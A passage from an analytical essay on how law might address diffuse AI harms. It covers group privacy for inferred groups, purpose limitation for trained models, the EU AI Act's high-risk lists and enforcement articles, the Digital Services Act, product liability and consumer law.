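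A group profile may not be true of every member. Asgarinia notes that if 90% of the patients in a group have a symptom, we cannot tell from that figure alone which patients have it. Yet a company that acts on the profile may treat all of them as if they had the symptom. A patient without it is then harmed because she belongs to the group, and correcting the data about her may not remove her from it.

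### Whether a group can hold a right

The main debate about group rights of this kind is in the essay collection *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017). Linnet Taylor's chapter discusses the same nightlife district in Eindhoven as Purtova does. Taylor points out that people who went out there, whoever they were, became part of a group targeted with lights, colours and scents. She concludes that groups need protection as entities.

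Luciano Floridi gives this idea a philosophical basis. He argues that people create a group by choosing a property for some purpose. This answers the common objection that groups are too unstable to have rights, since the passengers on a bus change at every stop. Someone looking for children who need an adult will pick out a different set of passengers from someone checking pensioners' discounts. The profiler has therefore already defined the group, and can violate its privacy even if the members never find out.

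The editors distinguish "their" privacy, the sum of the members' privacy, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group as a whole. They compare the first to a set that is blue because all its members are blue, and the second to a set that is heavy although each member is light. They also identify an interest in the group not being formed at all, which discrimination law largely misses. For example, a caller might object to an insurer sorting people by signs of depression even if her own premium stayed the same.

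Other contributors have doubts. Ugo Pagallo warns that a group's rights can conflict with those of its members. Bart van der Sloot observes that legal systems push groups to become organisations, so that courts know who represents them. Inferred groups can't easily organise in this way. The editors add that one person may belong to more than a thousand groups at once, and call giving rights to all these groups an almost Sisyphean task. Taylor and colleagues concede that group privacy had gained little or no acceptance in law when they wrote. They recommend developing it from specific problems, such as genetic profiling, and using it to supplement individual privacy.

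Asgarinia finds that inferred groups don't qualify under either of two standard theories of group rights. On the corporate theory, a group can hold rights if it has an identity separate from its members. The Gulf Oil Corporation, for example, remains the same company when employees leave. A cluster of callers has no such identity. On the collective theory, people jointly hold rights to goods that they can only produce together, such as a cultured society. The callers produce nothing together, because they don't know that their actions depend on one another's.

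Asgarinia still defends a right to group privacy on practical grounds, for example when releasing health information about a group would damage its members' relations with other people. That is a good reason to restrict the use of such information, but it does not show that the group itself must hold the right. Environmental law limits emissions without deciding whether the people downwind can hold rights as a group. Legislators could likewise regulate predictive models by imposing duties on whoever makes or uses them.

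### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right that stays closest to existing data protection law. As Sukriti and Srivastava summarise it, an organisation that uses a model to draw inferences would have to justify three things:

- why the data is a valid basis for the inference;
- why the inference is appropriate for the decision;
- whether the method is reliable.

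The organisation would owe this justification to the people it makes inferences about. Sukriti and Srivastava, who want India to adopt the right, think the organisation should disclose the justification before it processes any data, without waiting for someone to show harm.

The duty therefore falls on the insurer when it prepares to score callers. It would have to explain why a call about a policy is an acceptable source of medical information and why depression should affect the premium. It would also need evidence that a model trained on psychiatric patients works on ordinary callers. If 50 out of 1,000 callers have depression, and the model flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest, it will flag 40 callers with depression and 95 without it. Only about 30% of the flagged callers would have the condition. A hospital might accept that rate if a doctor examines every patient the model flags,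 but the rate is much harder to defend if an insurer uses the flags to raise premiums without any further check.

The right would be less effective against an accurate model. If depression does predict higher claims, the insurer can pass the reliability test, and the right would then protect callers only if someone were willing to declare the inference inappropriate. The right also wouldn't restrict the sale of the model, since the hospital makes no inference about any caller by selling it. If the insurer used average scores to decide which towns to stop serving, it would be unclear who could demand the justification.

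### Purpose limitation for trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want the law to intervene earlier. The GDPR already has a principle of purpose limitation, under which an organisation must state why it collects personal data and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Anonymisation ends that restriction. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would restore it with one rule for models and another for training data:

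- people may train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected;
- anyone who trains a model on a dataset must be able to prove the purposes for which it was originally collected, and the training and use of the model must follow them.

The hospital would owe the first duties. Before training, it would check that its purpose matched the one for which patients gave their recordings. It would also assess how others might misuse the model. If it found a possible high-risk use, such as one listed in Annex III, it would have to enter the model in a public register. Annex III includes health insurance pricing, so the hospital would have to register the depression model.

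The insurer would also have a duty not to use its copy to assess risk, directly or as one component of a larger model. It could not avoid this duty by buying the anonymised recordings and training its own model, because it would have to trace the recordings' original purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that UK Biobank, a large medical research database, shared anonymised data with insurance companies. All these duties would protect the public at large, and a supervisory authority would enforce them, so nobody would have to prove that they belonged to an affected group.

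Developers could still publish a model for anyone to download, but users would have to keep to its stated purpose. If the developer had to register the model, the authority would first decide whether to allow publication. It could instead require "hosted access", which lets outsiders send queries to a model without obtaining a copy. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the AI Act was final and worried that its exemption for open-source models would let risky uses escape regulation. The final exemption does not cover high-risk systems. This limit answers part of their concern, but it does not help anyone retrieve copies of a flawed or misused model.

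The proposal closes the gap in the hospital case better than a right to reasonable inferences would, because it applies to the sale and to the years in which the insurer merely holds the model. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the purpose for which personal training data was originally collected, but does not require them to keep to that purpose.

Enforcement would be difficult, though. If the insurer built the model into a larger one, the combined system might never display or store a depression score, and an inspector would have to find out where its parts came from. The wording also matters. On their project page, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, who wrote *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, ask only that the purposes of the dataset and the model be "compatible". The GDPR uses the same test, which they criticise because organisations judge compatibility for themselves.

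A more basic problem is that the rule prevents changes of purpose, but some harmful models are only ever used for their original purpose. An insurer could collect recordings from its own customers and say from the start that it will use them to train a pricing model. The GDPR would govern the collection, but the new rule would add little. The same is true if the bank openly gathers repayment records to decide which branches to close.

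### Group data protection under the AI Act and the GDPR

A 2026 proposal for "group data protection" would recognize inferred groups in both laws, building on the AI Act's phrase "groups of persons". The Act already requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and some users must assess which groups it is likely to affect. But these duties work best for groups that somebody can name in advance. The proposal would define groups to include short-lived ones that a machine creates without their members' knowledge.

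Providers would have to consider such groups throughout the life of a high-risk system, and a separate group impact assessment would become compulsory. If an inferred group suffered harm, the law would presume the organisation using the system indirectly liable. The organisation could rebut this by showing that its purpose in drawing the inference was not to infringe rights or put people at a legal or economic disadvantage. The GDPR's definition of a data subject would expand to include groups. Organisations would then have to tell groups how they target people, and a representative could complain on behalf of the whole group.

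The insurer using the depression model would have to assess what happens to callers with high scores, including those without depression, and tell them that the category exists. If it used the scores to raise premiums, it could hardly rebut the presumption of liability by saying that it never meant to disadvantage anyone economically. The expanded definition of a data subject would matter most if the insurer used average scores to decide which towns to withdraw from. Residents of those towns would then have a claim as a group, which the present GDPR does not give them.

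Informing an inferred group is harder than informing a customer. To write to every member, the insurer would have to identify them, which might create personal data it had not previously needed. A public notice avoids this, but few people will recognise themselves in a description of their speech patterns. Compensation is similarly difficult because EU collective actions generally compensate only identifiable people.

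The political prospects are mixed. The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have allowed groups of people to complain to a regulator, but the final text does not include this right. An association can still complain, because the Act allows any natural or legal person to do so. Reviews of both laws in 2028 offer a chance to revive the idea, although the EU is currently trying to simplify its digital rules. As a smaller step, regulators could add effects on inferred groups to the criteria for a data protection impact assessment. They could do this quickly, but it would not cover organisations that process no personal data.

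### Community rights over data in India

In 2020 an Indian government committee of experts on non-personal data proposed that communities could have rights over data about them, even if the data identified nobody. A trustee, such as a public body or a non-profit organisation, would exercise those rights, and the organisations holding the data would owe the community a duty of care. Sukriti and Srivastava report that the committee also recommended a Non-Personal Data Authority, which would take group privacy into account, but did not explain how this would work.

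The duty would apply when the hospital held or shared its anonymised recordings. If people with depression counted as a community, a patients' charity might act as their trustee and object to the hospital selling the recordings to the insurer. It is less clear whether the trustee could object to the sale of the trained model, which is a product of the data. The committee also wanted to make non-personal data more available for economic and public purposes. A trustee might therefore ask the hospital to share the recordings more widely, which would help other researchers but also give more people the data to build such a model.

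The idea never became law in India. A draft data protection bill in 2021 covered both personal and non-personal data, but the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers only personal data. Two draft government policies in 2022 dealt with wider access to data, and Sukriti and Srivastava criticise both for neglecting privacy. They had found no new policy on the subject by March 2026. India's proposal therefore shows how community rights could be designed, but there is no evidence from India of how trustees or companies would behave under them.

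### Who speaks for the group, and what research would lose

Any proposal that gives rights to a group must specify who exercises them. A charity for people with depression could speak for diagnosed patients, but the insurer's category would also contain many people the model had wrongly flagged. A patient may want better diagnostic software, a wrongly flagged caller wants to leave the category, and a caller with a low score might welcome a cheaper policy. Alessandro Mantelero makes a similar point in *Group Privacy* about a news website that profiles readers as a "male conservative sports fan". One reader likes the result, another finds it inaccurate, and a third fits the description but dislikes personalised news.

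A representative can also harm the people it represents. Pagallo fears that group rights will favour the majority over weaker members, and the editors compare this to the feminist objection that an absolute right to privacy at home protects violent husbands. They also warn that authorities might assess risks to a population and then claim to have respected everyone's individual rights. One precaution is to let members keep their own claims whatever the representative decides. Another is to rely less on representatives by letting regulators investigate before processing begins and without a complaint, as Taylor and colleagues suggest. European data protection authorities can already open investigations on their own initiative, but they would need wider powers to examine models and data that are not personal.

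Some of these proposals would burden research more than others. The researchers in Haiti could not have asked everyone fleeing a cholera area to agree to a group profile. Statisticians also need to compare groups to find discrimination, so a broad right not to be grouped could hide the harm it was supposed to prevent. A duty to justify inferences would interfere less with research if it applied only when someone used the inferences to make decisions about people.

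Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that purpose limitation would help research, because patients would be more willing to volunteer if they knew an insurer could not use the results. They would not extend the AI Act's duties to research projects, and would allow models to be shared for research. Their argument about trust is plausible, but they do not measure how much trust the rule would create or how many useful projects it would prevent. A strict reading of the rule could stop another laboratory from using the depression recordings to look for early signs of Parkinson's disease, unless the patients had agreed to medical research in general. Such broad consent would solve that problem but make the limit vaguer.

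Most of these ideas have vague limits. If every category that a computer produces counts as a group, almost any statistic could create legal duties, and the result would resemble the "law of everything" that worries Purtova. Attaching duties to a model avoids having to define the group, but then somebody has to define the model's purpose. The hospital might describe its purpose as "medical care". If a health insurer then said it wanted to find customers with depression early and offer them treatment, a regulator would have to decide whether that was the same purpose, even if the insurer promised not to change anyone's premium.

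## The view that AI statutes need a general test of harm

Rules that protect groups or restrict models depend on somebody defining the group or the model's purpose. Another proposal would base legal duties on harm itself. If an AI system harmed people or society, its provider would owe these duties even if no list included the system's use. The test could replace lists such as Annex III or, more modestly, cover uses they miss.

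Suppose a general-purpose chatbot regularly tells tenants that they have 30 days to challenge a rent increase, when the law gives them 60. Most lose nothing, because they would never have challenged it, but some give up a good claim. The GDPR's duty to keep personal data accurate does not apply, because the false statement is about a rule, not a person. Advising tenants is also not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act. The provider has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine, but the Act's high-risk duties do not require it to get the deadline right.

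### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) supplied much of the vocabulary for this view. Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, whose members may be strangers to one another. Societal harm sets back an interest that everyone shares, including people who never encounter the system. One of Smuha's examples is a facial recognition system biased against people of colour. It harms each person it discriminates against, and those harms together make up the collective harm. It also damages the interest that people of every colour have in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which Smuha counts as a separate, societal harm.

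In the chatbot example, a tenant who gives up her claim suffers individual harm, and all such tenants together suffer collective harm. The societal harm is that the population becomes a little worse informed about its rights.

European law relies heavily on injured individuals to take action, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often won't. A person may never find out about the harm (the "knowledge gap problem"). Her loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit (the "threshold problem"), as with the ticket seller's 30 cents. Or she may have agreed to the practice in return for something she wanted, regardless of its effect on others (the "egocentrism problem"). Societal harm is also harder to trace, because it often appears long after the event, when many organisations have each contributed a little.

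Smuha models a solution on environmental law, which does not rely on citizens proving that pollution has made them ill. Authorities must consider the environmental effects of large projects before approving them, and the public can comment. The European Environment Agency publishes independent information, and people can go to court over decisions that ignored the rules. Smuha would give people similar rights over the use of AI, mainly where public authorities use it. A council that wanted to use software to allocate social housing would first publish an assessment of the software's effects on democracy and the rule of law, as well as on applicants, and residents could respond.

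The comparison is weakest on measurement, because the rule of law has no agreed unit, whereas an inspector can measure nitrogen dioxide. Smuha concedes this and suggests breaking such interests into parts, as the World Justice Project does in its Rule of Law Index. Such an index might show that a country's courts had become less independent, but it could hardly show how much of the change one AI system caused.

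Smuha also criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, and legislators later dealt with some of her objections, for instance by letting anyone complain to a regulator. Annex III covers emotion recognition, which Article 5 bans in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. It also covers systems meant to influence elections, where the main victim is arguably the public. But the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it poses risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also mostly requires systems to be assessed one at a time, which makes it easy to miss effects that build up across many of them.

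The chapter on general-purpose models comes closer to what Smuha wants, because its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on "society as a whole". However, the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which excludes errors that a small model can also make, such as getting a tenancy deadline wrong.

### Errors that wrong nobody in particular

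*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI-generated text. Some of the errors it describes have an obvious victim. For example, ChatGPT told a Norwegian user that he had murdered his children. This is false information about an identifiable person, so he can invoke the GDPR. Another error it describes is the claim that the Eiffel Tower inspired a worldwide movement in green architecture. That claim has no data subject, and a reader who believes it is hardly worse off.

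Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who proposed the right to reasonable inferences, and their co-author Chris Russell use the term "careless speech" for confident AI-generated text that contains small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. The worry is that a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to many people. If a million tenants ask it the same question, many will get the same wrong answer and find that their neighbours agree with it. Mistakes made by a thousand advice workers would differ, so tenants who compared notes would notice them. Li and colleagues add that a model can create a "consensus illusion" by presenting one side of an unresolved dispute as settled.

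They also argue that better accuracy can make matters worse, because people stop checking. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and users catch nine out of ten errors, so that 1% of answers mislead them. If the error rate falls to 2% but users stop checking, 2% of answers mislead them, although a regulator that looked only at the error rate would record a large improvement.

This argument is plausible, but Li and colleagues support it with concepts and examples and do not measure any loss of public knowledge. Measuring that loss would require knowing what people would have believed without chatbots, and in some cases those beliefs would have been worse.

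*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), argues that the evidence for population-wide effects is stronger than people often acknowledge. It cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. A message encouraging people to vote had a tiny effect on each user, but the researchers estimated that it produced about 340,000 extra votes. This is good evidence that small influences can add up when they all push in the same direction. Scattered factual errors may not add up in this way, so the experiment gives more support to the case against systems that steer people than to the case against careless ones.

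### Whether a longer list would be enough

Lawmakers could respond by adding to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the EU AI Act. *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (Wachter, 2024) names several areas that the list leaves out, including media, recommender systems, scientific research, most of finance, most types of insurance, and the chatbots and pricing algorithms that consumers deal with. Wachter doesn't think transparency duties make up for these omissions. Chatbots have given dieting tips to people with eating disorders, and telling those people they were talking to a chatbot would not have made the tips safer.

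Wachter's other main criticism is of Article 6(3), which lets providers exempt some systems with listed uses from the high-risk duties. The Commission's original draft applied those duties to every system with a listed use. Parliament and the Council added the exemption even though Parliament's legal office had criticised it. A provider can put a system on the market once it has finished its own assessment, without outside approval. The public cannot see the assessment, and a regulator has to ask for it. Wachter also points out that private companies using AI to hire people do not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

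Wachter therefore supports the view only in part. Article 6(3) is itself a test of harm, since it depends on whether a system poses a significant risk. She would have preferred a clear presumption based on the intended use, with more high-risk categories, more bans and more external checks. Her criticism shows how a harm test can weaken a list if the provider applies the test in private. A general test would have to add to the listed duties without letting providers avoid them, and someone other than the provider would have to apply it.

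A longer list would still cover only the uses somebody had thought of. If Annex III listed consumer chatbots, the tenants would gain some protection, but residents whose bank used AI to choose which branches to close would not.

### What became of "groups of persons"

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted amendments to the draft Act that would have widened it. Many added the phrase "groups of persons" beside references to individuals. One defined a significant risk partly by its ability to affect "a plurality of persons" or a particular group, and another defined an "affected person" as any natural person or group of persons. Providers would have had to explain their system's logic with regard to groups. Organisations assessing effects on fundamental rights would have had to involve representatives of the groups concerned.

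Parliament never said what counted as a group, or how many people a "plurality" needed to become one. The final Act dropped both definitions and the proposed right of groups to complain. It kept the involvement of representatives only as a suggestion in the preamble.

Besides the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities and the impact assessments, the phrase still appears in Article 5's bans on manipulation and social scoring and in the rules on training data for high-risk systems. The duty to support AI literacy among staff also mentions groups. The text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus kept that wording when it rewrote the duty.

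In all these places the phrase describes whom a ban protects or whom a company should consider, but it never gives the group a claim. The right to an explanation in Article 86 belongs to a person subject to an individual decision. Complaints under Article 85 and representative actions by approved organisations must both concern an infringement of the Act, so neither would help the residents who lost their bank branches.

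### The safety valves in the AI Act

The Act provides several ways to deal with harms its drafters did not foresee. The slowest is the review under Article 112. Each year, the Commission must consider whether to amend Annex III or the bans in Article 5, and report to Parliament and the Council. It does not have to review Annex III's eight area headings until August 2028.

If the Commission finds a gap, Article 7 lets it add a use to Annex III by delegated act. The use must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission considers, among other things, how many people the harm could reach, whether it falls disproportionately on a particular group and whether it can be reversed. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.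 Advice to tenants might fit the area on essential services, but the Commission would have to find it at least as risky as a listed use such as credit scoring. Adding a new area or a new ban requires ordinary legislation.

Article 79 looks more like a general test. A national market surveillance authority must evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, whether or not Annex III lists the system's use. But the authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. Few of the Act's duties apply to the tenants' chatbot, so the authority may well find that it complies with all of them.

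Article 80 deals with providers that misuse the exemption in Article 6(3). An authority that suspects an exempted system is high-risk can reclassify it and order the provider to comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid its duties. Authorities can use this power only for systems with listed uses.

Article 82 comes closest to what supporters of the view want. It applies when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or "other aspects of public interest protection". The authority must then require the company to remove the risk. The reference to public interest is broad enough to include some societal harm, but the article covers only high-risk systems. Oddly, this means a credit-scoring system that follows every rule can face an order because of its effects, while the chatbot, which has far fewer rules to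 follow, cannot.

The AI Omnibus has changed who would investigate the chatbot. If its provider also developed the underlying model, the Commission's AI Office will usually have exclusive responsibility for it, and can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. This should bring more expertise to investigations, but it does not change what counts as a breach.

The annual review is the only mechanism for updating the AI Act's lists that has a real track record so far. Bertuzzi reported in March that the Commission had missed its August 2025 deadline for the first review (*AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*, 2026). The Commission published the review on 20 May as *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026). The report proposed no change to Annex III, largely because the high-risk rules did not yet apply,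 and marked several uses for monitoring, including mental health chatbots.

The Commission's evidence was poorly suited to finding diffuse harms. Around a fifth of the 547 responses to its consultation suggested additions to Annex III, and it counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. It also examined 3,791 incidents in an OECD database. About 30% deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably belonged to one of Annex III's areas. The report says that a "considerable number" of incidents in those areas were not clearly covered by a listed use. But the database draws mostly on news coverage, and journalists will report a fraud or a fake video of a politician long before they notice a wrong deadline repeated to a million tenants.

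The review did identify one gap in the bans, which did not cover systems that generate sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. Legislators closed it in July through the AI Omnibus, but they were already pushing for a ban in March, so the review probably added support for a decision they were already making.

The Commission did not use Article 7 after its review, and no authority appears to have published a decision under Articles 79, 80 or 82. Enforcement of the bans began only in August 2026, and Articles 80 and 82 will apply to few cases until the duties under Annex III start in December 2027. It is too early to say that these powers have failed, but their wording will still limit them once regulators start using them.

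### Open-ended duties elsewhere

The EU already has a more open-ended law for large online platforms. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and effects on elections, civic discourse, public health and mental well-being. Companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, and pay for an independent audit.

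In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. It suspected that TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing whether they were addictive. That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU, and the Commission did not have to identify anyone who had become addicted.

Kommerskollegium is more critical of the DSA, arguing that it sets no enforceable threshold for when a gradual, lawful erosion of people's judgement requires action. The TikTok case only partly answers this objection, because the Commission could rely on a missing assessment. A company that wrote a thorough assessment and then did very little would be harder to challenge. The duties also apply only to large platforms and search engines, so they would cover the tenants' chatbot only if it formed part of one, and would not cover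 the bank at all.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone further, at least in the text of its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The convention has no list of uses, and it requires countries that join to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI poses to all three interests in its title. Democracy and the rule of law therefore count in their own right, much as Smuha proposed.

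However, the convention lets governments choose how to address risks from private companies, and they may exclude national security. A tenant would have to rely on whatever national law her government passed to implement it. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it binds only those that ratify it.

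Canada's failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act shows how much depends on the definition of harm. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Companies responsible for "high-impact" systems would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm, which the bill defined as physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. Separate rules on biased output covered discrimination on the grounds in Canadian human rights law. The bill would have counted a tenant's financial loss from a missed deadline as harm, but not the public's poorer understanding of tenancy law.

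The bill originally left the definition of high-impact systems to later regulations. After complaints that nobody could tell whom the bill covered, the minister proposed an initial list of classes of high-impact systems in 2023. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

### Certainty, cost and discretion

The Canadian minister's retreat to a list illustrates the main objection to a general test, that developers need to know their duties before they build anything. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, gives this objection some support. Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" because the old one was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They also found that delays to technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. If companies struggled with a term as specific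 as "safety component", they would struggle much more with "harm to society".

A general test could also be expensive. A small firm with 40 minor products might have to pay for 40 assessments, most of which would find nothing. The test would also give regulators wide discretion. Officials who decided which errors damaged public knowledge would come close to ruling on what is true, and a government could use the same power against a chatbot that criticised it.

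Kommerskollegium argues that regulation need not stifle innovation, since companies still develop new medicines, food additives and financial products even though all of these face prior assessment. It also points to European chemicals law, which began with rules for particular substances and later moved to a broader system that covers combined exposure. These are fair examples of ambitious regulation, but a medicines regulator can order a trial that measures blood pressure, and nobody knows how to run an equivalent trial for civic discourse. Kommerskollegium proposes no new legislation and mainly wants authorities to make better use of the DSA and the existing bans on manipulation.

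The AI Omnibus is a better answer to the concern about legal certainty. Its new bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material cover systems intended to produce such material. They also cover systems whose design makes it a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble's examples of safeguards include filters and refusal training. Lawmakers can therefore write a rule about what a system does without relying on its stated purpose, although it helped here that they had already agreed on exactly which outcome to prevent.

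A more cautious option would be to extend Article 82 to all AI systems. Providers would have no extra duties until a regulator had identified a risk, given reasons and ordered a remedy. A court could review the order. This would avoid most of the cost of assessing harmless products. In the tenants' case, the regulator could order the provider to correct the deadline or, as Li and colleagues suggest for language models generally, to make the chatbot show how uncertain its answers are. The regulator would still have to notice the problem first, which is why Smuha's proposal for an independent monitoring body matters. An order would also come too late for tenants who had already missed the deadline.

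Smuha raises two further difficulties. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and it is unclear how far that power could support rules that protect society in general. Many societal harms are also not specific to AI. A test in an AI statute would not apply, for example, if the bank chose its closures from a printed table.

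## The view that liability, consumer, discrimination and competition law should fill the gap

Several older laws apply regardless of the technology used, so they treat the bank's printed table and an AI system in the same way. A court hearing a product liability or discrimination claim can decide who suffered harm and who is responsible without having to find that personal data was involved or that the AI Act lists the system's use. On this view, legislators should rely on those laws, and strengthen them where necessary, instead of adding another test to the AI Act.

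Much of the theory comes from the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Ignacio Cofone. They mainly want to rebuild privacy law around harm, so they give a general reason to prefer harm-based rules but do not defend every statute discussed here.

### Regulating what data does

Engelmann and Nissenbaum defended special categories of sensitive data because they doubted that AI can infer so much. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove (2024) accepts that it can and rejects the categories, which he thinks put most organisations in breach of the law. He argues that lawmakers can't settle anything important by looking at data alone, and that protection should depend on the harm and risk of collecting, using or transferring it.

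Solove (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* that it makes no difference to a customer whether a company collects a fact about her or deduces it. The American retailer Target, for example, worked out which customers were pregnant from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products. With some exceptions, American law forbids employers to request, require or buy workers' genetic information, but an employer might be able to use a model to infer it. Solove welcomes a right to reasonable inferences but considers it far from enough, and wants the makers of AI tools to have duties to restrict harmful uses.

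Solove does not want those duties only in AI statutes. In *A Regulatory Roadmap to AI and Privacy*, he compares passing laws that deal only with AI to pulling weeds without digging up the roots. More recently, he has called for liability for negligent design and for algorithms that cause harm, modeled on how governments treat food and drug companies, according to *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. That comparison also supports checks before sale, since regulators review medicines before anyone can sell them.

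Cofone (2024) argues in *Harm and Power in the Information Economy* that legislators are no better than individuals at foreseeing every harm, because the harm depends on what a company infers and how it later uses the inference. Cofone compares data protection to driving, where the law requires working lights and sets speed limits, but a careless driver who obeys those rules and still causes a crash has to pay for the damage. Under most data protection laws, by contrast, a company that follows the required procedures and keeps its promises may owe nothing for the harm it causes.

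*The Privacy Fallacy* (Cofone, 2023) proposes a new type of liability for the consequences of data practices. Its chapter *Pervasive Data Harms* argues that courts should compensate the loss of privacy itself as well as any resulting financial or physical damage. *Privacy Fallacies and Fatalism* (Penney, 2026) supports the approach and says the law should recognise more kinds of intangible harm.

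This liability would fit the case of the insurer that scores callers for depression. It would less clearly help people in a district that loses its bank branches. Replying to critics in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1*, Cofone (2025) suggests defining privacy harm as the exploitation of people "through their personal information". The bank may have no personal information about many of the residents, who would have to look to other areas of law.

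### Product liability

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) holds manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. It extends the definition of a product to software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, not just the purpose its maker intended. This differs significantly from the AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot could not defend itself simply by saying it had marketed the chatbot for drafting text. The provider also remains responsible for defects caused by later updates or by machine learning under its control.

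The directive compensates only three types of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property that people use exclusively for work;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless people use that data for professional purposes.

Victims can also recover losses that result from this damage, such as income lost after an injury, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. But pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

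The directive could therefore help with some unlisted uses of AI. If a chatbot's dieting tips made someone's eating disorder worse, she might have a claim. But the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a court would have to decide whether the tips were a defect in the software or just information it delivered. The tenant who gave up a good claim because of a wrong deadline would get nothing, because she lost only money, and neither would the ticket buyers, for the same reason. Wachter points out that people who lose a job, a loan or a university place because of a faulty algorithm would get nothing either.

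Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and the court will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. Wachter still expects victims to struggle, because a company can comply by disclosing documents that only an expert could understand. The preamble would partly address this by letting courts require evidence in an easily understandable form.

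Each country also has to write the directive into national law. Five days before the start date, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims that require the victim to show fault. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the defendant's fault had led to the system's output. Victims of discrimination by recruitment software, for example, would have found it easier to sue, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025).

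The proposal had little support. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page records that the internal market committee considered it premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were poor even before the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris just ahead of the announcement. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals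 on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The withdrawal weakened this view less than it might seem, because the proposal was limited. Wachter had pointed out that it covered only fully automated decisions, so a company might have avoided it by adding a human with no real influence. Its disclosure duties applied only to high-risk systems under the AI Act, so they would not have covered the tenants' chatbot. National law would still have largely determined whether victims could claim for discrimination or other intangible harm.

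Some politicians want a new directive on AI liability. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal of the earlier proposal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that lawmakers were divided, and quoted a Green MEP: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But product liability law already covers exploding chargers, so a new directive would make more difference if it dealt with financial loss and discrimination.

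### Consumer law

Consumer law deals with financial loss. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans businesses from misleading consumers or putting undue pressure on them. It also bans any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. An authority can act before anyone has lost money, whether or not the business used personal data.

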